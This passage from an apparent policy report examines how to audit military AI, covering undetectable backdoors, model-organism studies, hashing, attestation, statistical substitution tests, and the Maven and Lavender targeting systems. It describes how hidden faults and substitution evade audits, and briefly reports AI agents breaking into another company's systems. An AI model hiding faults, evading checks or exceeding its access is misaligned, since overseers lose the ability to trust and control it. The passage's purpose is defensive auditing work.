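Better tools would not remove every limit. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a hidden fault that nobody can feasibly detect by querying the model. They also proved that, for certain training methods, an auditor cannot feasibly detect the fault even with the architecture, the weights and the training data.

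The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve with any realistic amount of computing. "Undetectable" means that no efficient test can distinguish the faulty model from a sound one, though an auditor with unlimited time might succeed. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger result for particular methods that rely on random features, but not for the way companies now train large language models. The proofs show that such faults are possible but do not estimate how often anyone plants them.

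*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat from faults that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If a training procedure teaches a model to recognise a trigger, the rule for recognising it can be learned from those examples. An auditor with the weights and an equally large set of labelled examples can therefore repeat the procedure and recover the rule. An attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no fault that was both effective and impossible to recover.

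Kaneko assumes that the auditor already has inputs that trigger the fault, but a military tester is unlikely to have them before something goes wrong. The proof is also less reassuring about vendors than about outsiders, because it does not cover faults introduced through the weights or the random numbers used in training. A vendor controls the whole training process, while an outsider who slips bad examples into public data can usually influence only the data.

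An inspection right that begins at delivery cannot close this gap. Under the stronger result of Goldwasser and colleagues, a dishonest trainer needs to control only the random numbers used in training, so a buyer would want someone else to supply them and witness the training. A buyer could conceivably arrange this for a small detector built to order, but it is hard to imagine for a commercial language model that the vendor finished training before the government ordered it.

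### From research models to a fielded one

Researchers usually plant a behaviour with brief fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops over a long training run. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also notes that results vary with how researchers trained the model, and that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

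Damage to a research model can also make a white-box tool look less effective than it would be on a commercial product. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined two published sets of research models and found that planting the behaviour had often damaged the model's general abilities. The logit lens, a white-box tool that translates a model's intermediate computations into words, revealed the behaviour more readily in the models that had kept their abilities. But some training methods also left obvious traces inside the model, which make other tools look more effective than they would be on a commercial product. The published success rates are useful for comparing methods, but they are a poor guide to the chance of catching a fault in a particular military system.

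The auditors in these experiments mostly examined a model alone. A fielded system also has a vendor's filters, an integrator's database connections and an operator who accepts or rejects the output. The auditors also knew that somebody had probably planted something in the model. A military tester who receives a product from a reputable company starts without that expectation and may stop looking sooner.

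The most important difference may be in access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. The two sides had agreed on seven questions beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

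## Checking that the model in use is the model that was audited

An audit result applies only to the files and settings that the auditor examined. If the host later runs something else, even by accident, a thorough audit is no guide to the answers an analyst receives. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 bug in Anthropic's serving software that stopped Claude from choosing the most likely next word. Some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and the bug went unnoticed for weeks. An inspector who checked only the weights file would have found nothing wrong, because the fault lay outside the weights.

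### A hash of the weights

The simplest link between an audit and the system in use is a hash, or fingerprint, of the weights file. The tester computes one during the audit. Later, someone with access to the server hashes the file there, and if the two hashes match, the files are identical. The vendor can allow this without giving anyone a copy of the weights, because nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. But the government has to trust whoever computes the second hash. A dishonest vendor could send the correct value from its records while running another model.

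A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Operators often compress a model by storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, so that it runs on smaller or cheaper hardware. The compressed file has a different hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 popular collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the compression for an outsider to repeat it and get the same file, although the original weights and calibration data were available for as many as 148.

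Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of these collections. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, seven files matched the originals exactly on one type of processor and five did on another. The problem was therefore mostly poor record-keeping, and a contract could require vendors to record these details.

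A military buyer could instead test the compressed file and record its hash. Liu and Tsai object that a signature on a compressed file proves who produced it, but not that it was faithfully derived from the original. Their objection matters if the buyer relies on an audit of the original, but much less if it repeats the audit on the compressed file. Repeating the audit for each version becomes expensive when an integrator prepares separate ones for a data centre, a vehicle and a drone.

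Even the right file can change after the computer loads it into memory. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) embeds secret-key checks in the compressed weights, and the chip verifies them as it reads the weights. For one very small language model, the checks added 0.41 per cent to the time taken to read the weights. This protection makes most sense for field equipment that an enemy might get hold of.

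### Joining the hash to the rest of the configuration

In March, testers audit the invented system from earlier, which looks for rocket launchers near a river crossing. In June, an analyst asks it which vehicles at the crossing are launchers. The detector has flagged five vehicles, and the current intelligence file lists two of them as decoys. The table shows how the system's answer could change if someone altered one part of the system without changing the weights.

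| Change since the audit | Hash of the weights | Answer the analyst receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Matches | Three launchers and two decoys |
| The system prompt now asks only for launchers that two sources confirm | Matches | One launcher |
| A new filter removes vehicles within 300 metres of a hospital | Matches | Two launchers and two decoys |
| The retrieval tool reads a February copy of the intelligence file | Matches | Five launchers |

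An investigator who checked only the weights would clear the system in every case, including the last, when the analyst might recommend a strike on a decoy. The new filter might be a good idea, but the analyst needs to know that it has hidden a vehicle.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that on three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with an unannounced change to its system prompt. Two of the changes were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

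The tester can guard against this by hashing every part of the configuration and then hashing the results together:

C = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the hashes of the weights, system prompt, filter rules, threshold settings and other parts, ‖ means joining them end to end, and H is the hash function. Editing one letter of the system prompt changes C. The configuration record should also list the separate hashes so an investigator can see which part changed.

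The tester then signs the dated record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has edited it since. The signature does not prove that the servers followed the list, and someone could still delete a record. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, recommends tamper-evident logs. One way to build such a log is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it, so that deleting an entry leaves the next one with a hash that doesn't match.

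Retrieved data needs different treatment because an intelligence database may change every few minutes. The signed record can specify which sources the model may search and under what permissions, and the system can log a hash of each document it retrieves for an answer. In the example, that log would show that the analyst's answer relied on the February file.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation supplies evidence of what the machine loaded, which the auditor can check against the signed record of what the tester approved. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the operating system and the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads, then signs a report of that hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved value. To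 prevent the host from replaying an old report, the auditor can send a random number for the processor to include in the new one.

A successful check is evidence that the machine started with the approved software in a genuine protected environment, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. The software could still read a new system prompt from an ordinary settings file after startup. To prevent this, the software has to reject any prompt, filter or threshold that lacks a valid signature.

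*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that uses attestation to tie test results to a deployed model. After an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use it to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit. An investigator of an air strike would want the same kind of proof. The prototype ran slowly on ordinary processors, but its developers estimated that a version for suitable graphics chips might have an overhead "as small as 5×".

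Measurements on such a chip were much better. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 with and without the protection. The protection reduced output by about 15 per cent when the chip handled one request at a time and by less than 3 per cent when it handled 64 at once. The first word of an answer arrived 9 to 16 per cent later. These delays would hardly matter to an analyst. But the largest models run across many chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a report from a single chip may not give auditors enough information.

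Attestation requires the host's cooperation, suitable hardware and an approved hash for every program involved. If the vendor keeps the code of its safety stack secret, the auditor can confirm that the code has not changed since the audit but does not know what it does. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* suggests repeating the process on hardware from several manufacturers so that each party can choose which one to trust, though a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then expose the model.

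### Statistical tests of the answers

Many methods for verifying a model need privileged access that hosted services do not offer, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes. A tester who can only send prompts can still compare the answers with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports an early experiment with this approach.

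Language models usually choose words partly at random, so two different answers do not prove that two different models wrote them. Gao and colleagues therefore collected several answers to each prompt from both sources. They checked whether answers from different sources resembled each other less than answers from the same source did. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

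P stands for the trusted copy's answers and Q for the service's. x and x′ are two random answers from P, y and y′ are two from Q, E means the average, and k is a score for how similar two answers are. The most effective score counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same token (a word or part of a word).

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two from the service also agree at 12, and one from each agree at only 9. The discrepancy is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, whereas identical models would give a value near zero. The tester then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the discrepancy to see whether chance could explain the 6. If very few shuffles give a value that large, the two sources probably differ.

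In simulations with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent with an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses where companies offer particular models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the Llama weights Meta had published. Each test used 200 or 250 answers from the endpoint, and each audit cost less than $1. Some endpoints' answers were further from those of the published weights than an entirely different model's would have been. The test could not identify the cause, because compression, a bug or a deliberate substitution could each produce a difference.

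Cai and colleagues found the method easier to evade than these results suggest. When the provider sent a random 20 per cent of requests to a compressed model, the test detected it about as often as it raised false alarms. On smaller models, the test detected the compressed version less than a fifth of the time even when it handled every request. A provider that recognises the test prompts can also send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that should be harder to evade, but the tester needs a working copy of the genuine model. For a closed model, the government may have only the answers it recorded on the day of the audit. It can use them to detect a later change, but not to check whether the vendor supplied the right model that day.

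Newer methods make frequent checks much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues track log probabilities, the numbers from which a model chooses its next token. These numbers shift slightly when anyone alters the weights, even if the visible answer stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the visible answers. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change to the model breaks the tie.

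The table shows how well each method tells altered models from unaltered ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last row comes from a separate experiment with a wider set of models, so small differences between the scores mean little.

| What the tester compares | Access needed | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers, with Gao and colleagues' test | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
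| Log probabilities of one token | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| First tokens on near-tied prompts | Text, with random variation at its minimum | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Both new methods found changes in commercial services. Tracking log probabilities on 189 endpoints for more than four months revealed 37 suspected changes. This method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, and two of the providers replied to questions but would not share details. The near-tied prompts revealed 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One provider confirmed in its public change log that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

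A vendor can block such tests without intending to. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require answers of at least 16 tokens from some models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. This requirement prevented the cheap one-token check there. A military contract should therefore guarantee the settings that the tests depend on.

If an integrator buys access through a reseller, the tester may also need to identify which model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of resold access, cautions that a match with another model's characteristic answers is evidence of substitution but not proof.

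### Recomputing the answers

A tester who holds a trusted copy of the model can check individual answers more directly. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider and the tester use the same seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The tester runs the prompt and answer through the trusted copy and checks whether it would have generated the same tokens. An honest provider's answers matched on more than 98 per cent of tokens. With 300 tokens, the test distinguished 4-bit compression from running the model honestly almost perfectly, with a score above 0.999. Detecting subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

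If the provider also sends a compact summary of the model's internal activity, an auditor can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. The summary shows that the approved model processed the text, but not that the model wrote the text. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds that checks on a model's last layer can miss prompts with a swapped name or adjective. In a targeting system, an attacker might need to change only the name of a village.

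Cryptographic proofs would let the auditor check which model is in use without seeing its weights. With *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the vendor commits to a set of weights and proves that an answer came from them. But such proofs are slow to compute. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes to prove one token from a model with 7 billion weights.

The method in *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks only a small share of requests, which keeps the loss in the service's output below 1 per cent. It is designed to catch providers that save money by cheating on many requests, and it offers little protection against someone who alters one answer at a crucial moment. If the auditor checks 1 per cent of requests at random, that answer has a 99 per cent chance of going unchecked.

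### Keys, patches and false alarms on a classified network

A classified network may have no internet connection, so the vendor cannot push an unnoticed update remotely. The isolation also makes verification harder, because somebody has to carry in each new model, patch and list of approved hashes, and only people with clearances can investigate an alarm.

Requiring both the vendor and the government to sign the model file avoids two problems. If the servers accept the vendor's signature alone, the vendor can authorise a version that nobody has tested. If they accept the government's signature alone, there could still be a dispute over whether the file came from the vendor. The government's key would be safer with the testers than with the programme office, which is under pressure to deliver, and using it should require two officials. An administrator who can edit the servers' list of trusted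 keys can bypass both signature checks, so attestation should cover that list too.

Stolen keys also have to be cancelled, but servers on a disconnected network will keep accepting them until a courier brings an updated list of cancelled keys. The same delay affects attestation, because an auditor with an old list may accept a chip after the manufacturer has withdrawn the chip's certificate.

Patches create a conflict between security and the audit. Suppose the maker of the graphics chips fixes a serious flaw in the driver. Installing the patch leaves the hash of the weights unchanged but alters the attestation report, and it may slightly alter the model's answers. Waiting for a full audit would leave the flaw open for weeks. A workable arrangement is to let the network's security officer decide how urgently to install the patch, let the testers decide which tests to repeat, and enter both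 decisions in the configuration record. The conflict remains even if the model Anthropic delivers is static, as the company states, because other people maintain the drivers.

Harmless numerical differences can also look like tampering. Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. A language model does billions of such sums, and their order can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests arrive at the same time. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random variation switched off and got 80 different answers. Cai and colleagues compared their own copies of two models with commercial services on 100 prompts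 and never got an exact match.

The same problem affects compressed files. When Liu and Tsai compressed identical weights on two types of computer with default settings, the files differed in three of four formats. Changing one compiler setting made all four match, with no measurable loss of quality in the format they checked. Without that fix, a tester has to tolerate some differences, and an attacker can make changes small enough to fall within that tolerance. In their tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights could pass as ordinary variation, and their statistical check missed a carefully targeted change.

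The best protection against false alarms is a reference machine inside the classified network with the same chips and software as the operational one. Karvonen and colleagues could detect even a slight change in a model's randomness setting when the two machines matched, but their standard test missed the change for one model when they allowed for several kinds of hardware. Without such a machine, investigating false alarms could become unmanageable, because an hourly test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 88 a year for each system.

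Investigators should start by comparing the hashes and the configuration record, because those comparisons are exact. They can then look for recent patches and rerun the suspicious prompts on the reference machine. If every hash matches and the reference machine still gives the old answers, the cause is probably the operational machine's hardware or software that the hashes do not cover.

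## Maven Smart System: auditing targeting software built by several contractors

Maven Smart System, or Maven, is the US military's main software for choosing and striking targets. Several suppliers provide its models, data and programs. An auditor could confirm that each model is the approved version and still not know whether the parts work together properly, or whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is current. These gaps became a public issue after American missiles hit a school in Iran on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war.

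### Who supplies each part

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analytics company Palantir replaced it. As integrator, Palantir builds the platform and connects the government's data and other suppliers' models to it. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS.

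The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took charge of producing image-recognition models in 2022. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and ran its text functions. On 9 March 2026, nine days after the school strike, the deputy defence secretary ordered all oversight of the platform to move to that office within 30 days. An auditor investigating the first day of the war may therefore need records from both organisations.

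Language models, starting with Anthropic's Claude, reach Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). When Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership in November 2024, Amazon Web Services joined them as the cloud provider. CSIS does not name the companies that host the rest of Maven, and an auditor would need that list to request server logs.

The government supplies most of the data that the models process. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected its version of Maven to 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

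Military users can also add to the system with Maven Logic, a tool that lets them build and release language-model functions without writing code. A staff officer could write a prompt that changes what colleagues see, possibly without Palantir or the model's developer knowing. A configuration record for Maven would have to include these functions as well as Palantir's settings.

### From sensor to approval

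A target can reach the officer who approves a strike by at least two routes. In one, a model finds an object in live drone or satellite video and draws a yellow box around it, and an analyst checks the label. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then uses the same software to select the target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result.

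The other route starts with an entry in an intelligence database, such as one for a building that analysts identified years ago as a naval headquarters. The military feeds such entries into Maven, and planners turn them into a target list. Image recognition may play no part. According to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times (2026), the people who check a target have traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and operational commanders. Maven now sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews.

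The table follows a target through these stages. The last column is partly inference, because the contracts are not public.

| Stage | Who supplies or runs it | Where their knowledge or rights end |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and databases | Military and intelligence agencies | One agency may not know that another has recorded a change at the same site |
| Image recognition | NGA, sometimes outside companies | They can measure how often a model mislabels an object, but may not learn what users did with the label |
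| Joining the data and presenting targets | Palantir | It knows its own software, but does not own the language model and disclaims responsibility for the data |
| Answers in prose | Anthropic until 2026, then other developers | Anthropic knows how it trained Claude, but says it cannot see military prompts |
| Servers | Cloud companies or the military | They can show which files ran and who logged in, but not whether a target was valid |
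| Review and approval | Centcom | Reviewers know how the system produced a result only if the screen or the logs show it |

Because of these limits, an auditor would need Palantir, the integrator, to provide the prompts and data connections, and Anthropic, the developer, to give permission to examine the model weights. The Pentagon had its own agreement with Anthropic from July 2025, but an inspection right in that agreement would not automatically cover the copy of Claude that Palantir supplied inside Maven.

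The government therefore needs the right to inspect both companies' parts and to require the companies to cooperate in one joint test. Otherwise each company can truthfully report that its own part passed, even though nobody has tested the connection between the parts.

Detections from outside systems are even harder to audit. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which another company's AI system sent object detections into Maven, where AIP's language-model assistants could answer questions about them. If only the label and location arrive, an auditor working in Maven cannot see the original image, the score or which model produced the detection. A contract could require the supplier to include all three with every detection.

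Palantir knows some things about Maven's use that Anthropic does not. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company's employees include former senior military officials, some with high-level clearances at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa, who keep the software working. They could tell an investigator how officers used Maven day to day.

### Published figures on accuracy and speed

International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* puts Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts, but doesn't give a date or test conditions. The figures probably date from 2024, so they cannot describe the models that the military used in Iran. A single percentage would be hard to use anyway, because it doesn't show whether the system missed real targets or flagged false ones.

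Most of the other published figures measure speed. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. An unnamed NGA official credited language models with a fivefold gain in speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

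CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but these figures support only the claim about speed. Twenty people could produce as many targets as 2,000 while making either more or fewer mistakes. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war.

A buyer would want separate error rates for targets found in video and targets taken from a database. For video, testers can compare the model's labels with correctly labelled images. For the database, the more useful number is the share of entries that still describe a military site. Testers could draw 500 entries at random and have analysts check each against a new image. This would measure the quality of the government's data, which no test of Palantir's software or Anthropic's weights would reveal.

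### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base.

A preliminary military investigation found in March that the United States was responsible. According to The New York Times (2026), Centcom officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labelled the building a military target. Satellite images showed that a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016. They also showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink.

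The Pentagon has not released the full report. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, but by mid-October Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). A provision by Sara Jacobs in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not named a cause, according to a Russian news site's summary of an article in The Atlantic (*Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 72news.ru, 2026).

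The only official inquiry to publish its conclusions is a United Nations fact-finding mission, whose report is not binding. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

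Everything else about the cause comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists, though several accounts agree on the main point. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the main target database. The Decoder, summarizing American press coverage, reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating the entry and that the military relied on seven-year-old imagery.

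CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings that the intelligence was old and needed checking, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said this decision contributed directly to the strike.

The officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg also blamed the pace of planning and cuts to the units that work to prevent civilian deaths. Centcom's unit had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about this building.

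### What is known about AI's part

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. They thought human error was more likely. But by September, officials involved in the same investigation were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on the AI in Maven was one of several causes, and that some Centcom personnel had expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

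The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. People can rely too much on software that works as designed if they expect it to do a job it wasn't built for. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

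Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for data quality. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract. An audit of the contract and the code would miss such misunderstandings. To find them, an auditor could ask a sample of Centcom officers which checks Maven performs, then compare their answers with what it does.

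It is also unclear how Bloomberg's account fits with CNN's. The New Arab does not say whether the platform with the warnings was Maven or a separate system that supplied it. If it was separate, an auditor should check whether Maven imported the warning along with the entry. Reviewers had a visible alert if it did, but otherwise officers who worked only in Maven may have taken the missing alert as a sign that the entry was sound.

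Claude's role is less clear than Maven's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, described Maven as partly powered by Claude during the campaign, but this does not show that anyone used Claude on the Minab entry. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets, whereas the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes commanders using the combined system to generate target lists by criteria such as "radar station". Both could be accurate, because a model can select entries from a database without having created them. In that case, a search for Revolutionary Guard naval sites could have returned the school under the wrong label it already had.

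Biddle reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the company's tools were used in the strike. His answer is not evidence for or against Claude's involvement, but it is consistent with Anthropic's sworn statements that it cannot see what the military asks Claude. An investigator would therefore have to find out from the military and the companies that run the servers whether Claude was used.

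So the public does not know whether any language model read or summarised the Minab entry, whether software or a planner put it on the list for the first day, or what the reviewers saw on their screens.

### Records needed to reconstruct the decision

The records below could answer most of these questions. The likely holders are inferred from each organisation's role.

| Record | What it could show about Minab | Likely holder |
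|---|---|---|
| Database entry, with every edit and the dates of its images | When somebody last checked the site, and whether the entry carried an age warning | DIA and Centcom |
| Notes in unconnected systems | Who had recorded the school, and when | Intelligence agencies |
| Import log | Whether the image dates and warning reached Maven | Whoever runs Maven's servers |
| Model versions | Which models, if any, processed the entry | The host and Palantir |
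| Prompt, retrieved documents and answer | Whether a language model selected or summarised the site, and whether it left out a doubt | The host |
| Scores, ranking rules and thresholds | Why the site became a first-day target | Palantir and Centcom |
| What each reviewer's screen displayed | Whether the warning was visible at approval | The host, if Maven saves it |
| Overrides and approvals, with names and times | Who dismissed a warning, and how long each review took | Centcom |

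An investigator should start with the logs of model use. If they are complete and show that no language model was used on the entry, Claude can be ruled out. If one was used, the investigator can rebuild the February configuration on a test machine and submit the same request.

The investigator would then change one input at a time. Suppose the rebuilt system recommends the site in 98 of 100 runs with the original data, but in only 5 of 100 when the 2019 analyst's note is added. The note's absence would then explain most of the recommendations. If the system still recommended the site in 90 runs with the note included, the investigator would look for a fault in the model, the prompt or the ranking rule.

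A rerun cannot recreate the reviewers' state of mind on the first night of a war, but timestamps help a little. If an officer approved 40 targets in 20 minutes, she had an average of 30 seconds for each, whatever the written procedure required. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The records would show whether reviewers spent the time saved on checking targets.

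Delay makes reconstruction harder because operators overwrite logs and replace software. The Pentagon opened its investigation in March, but CNN's sources said that no full review of the intelligence had followed the strike, according to KEYT, a California broadcaster. The sources called the lack of a full review unprecedented for such a notable case.

Palantir has also changed Maven since February, adding functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The change is sensible, but if today's Maven flags the Minab entry, that doesn't show what officers saw in February. The new functions also need tests that count the stale entries they miss, because officers who once expected Maven to catch old data now have a better reason to trust it.

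### Replacing Claude

The most important change in Maven during 2026 was the removal of Claude, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Trump had given agencies six months from 27 February to stop using it. On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that everything on Maven or other Palantir systems had moved "months ago", and that the rest was on track to finish by the end of September.

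Michael gave no exact date for the switch on Maven. The United States began another series of strikes on Iran in July, according to 72news.ru, so an investigator examining one of them would first have to find out which language model the planners used.

In the remarks that Vincent quotes, Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. He did not describe any retesting or give error rates in those remarks. Some testing probably took place, since Anthropic says the department had tested each new version of Claude. But popularity and speed are poor substitutes for published test results, particularly when investigators have listed haste and overreliance among the causes of a strike on a school.

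Michael had said earlier in the year that the Pentagon could not simply turn on another model, because models take a lot of work to integrate with classified systems. An auditor would need a record of any prompts or database connections that changed during the integration of the replacement model.

The removal also complicates the Minab investigation. If Claude processed the entry, investigators would need the version used in February to rerun it. The Pentagon could keep a sealed copy with its testers while banning the model from operations, but if the hosts deleted every copy, only the logs would remain.

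### Why one new part can invalidate the old tests

A test of the whole system measures how its parts behave together. Suppose an image detector mislabels 50 vehicles in a test, and a language model that compares the labels with intelligence reports catches 40 of the mistakes, so 10 reach the analyst. A replacement language model scores higher on a general exam but catches only 20 of the 50, so 30 mistakes reach the analyst even though the detector has not changed.

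The parts may also depend on undocumented patterns in the language model's output. An integrator's program might pass on only the sites that the model labels "probable". If the new model uses that word for weaker evidence, more sites will get through under the same rule. Or the old model may have ended each summary with the image's date, so reviewers learned to look for it there. If the new model omits the date from its shorter summaries, a reviewer may not notice that the recommendation is based on a seven-year-old image.

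A faster model can also change the reviewers' work. If answers arrive in two seconds instead of twenty, planners may send more targets to the same number of lawyers and analysts. Tests of how well people caught errors at the old pace would then no longer apply, even if the new model made no more errors than the old one.

Some test results remain valid after a model is replaced. For example, the detector's error rate on a fixed set of images still holds if its weights, settings and inputs have not changed. Retesting can therefore focus on the connections between components. Testers could run saved requests through the old and new configurations and have analysts examine every target that appears on only one of the two resulting target lists. Analysts should also examine a sample of the targets on both lists, since the two models may make the same mistake.

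Testers could base another test on Minab. In a copy of the database, they would plant entries for sites that have since become schools or clinics, giving each entry a warning about its age or a contradictory note. They would then count how many of those warnings reach the officer who approves the strike, and how often the officer acts on them. They could repeat the test after any change to the language model, the database connection or the screen layout.

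The Pentagon's new policy will require more retesting. Michael wants several language models available so that the military never again depends on one. If Maven offered three language models and four versions of an image detector, there would be 12 combinations to test, and each user-built function could behave differently in every one. Maven would also have to log which model answered each question, because users could get different answers to the same request on the same day.

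## Lavender: what an audit of a targeting threshold has to examine

Changing a decision threshold can double the number of people on a target list without any change to the model. The most detailed public account of such a threshold concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military has used to find suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, reported that the army developed the system itself. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* names the developer as Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that stored intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud. Lavender is therefore not an example of a vendor contract, but it is relevant because a threshold works the same way whoever built the model, and armed forces rarely let this much about one become public.

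### What the officers described

Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. As Fortune (2024) summarises their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It marked as many as 37,000 people who scored above a cut-off as suspects.

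One officer told Abraham that the army lowered the score threshold for attacks on days when too few people met it. The number of suspects also depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and at times the list included police officers and civil defence workers.

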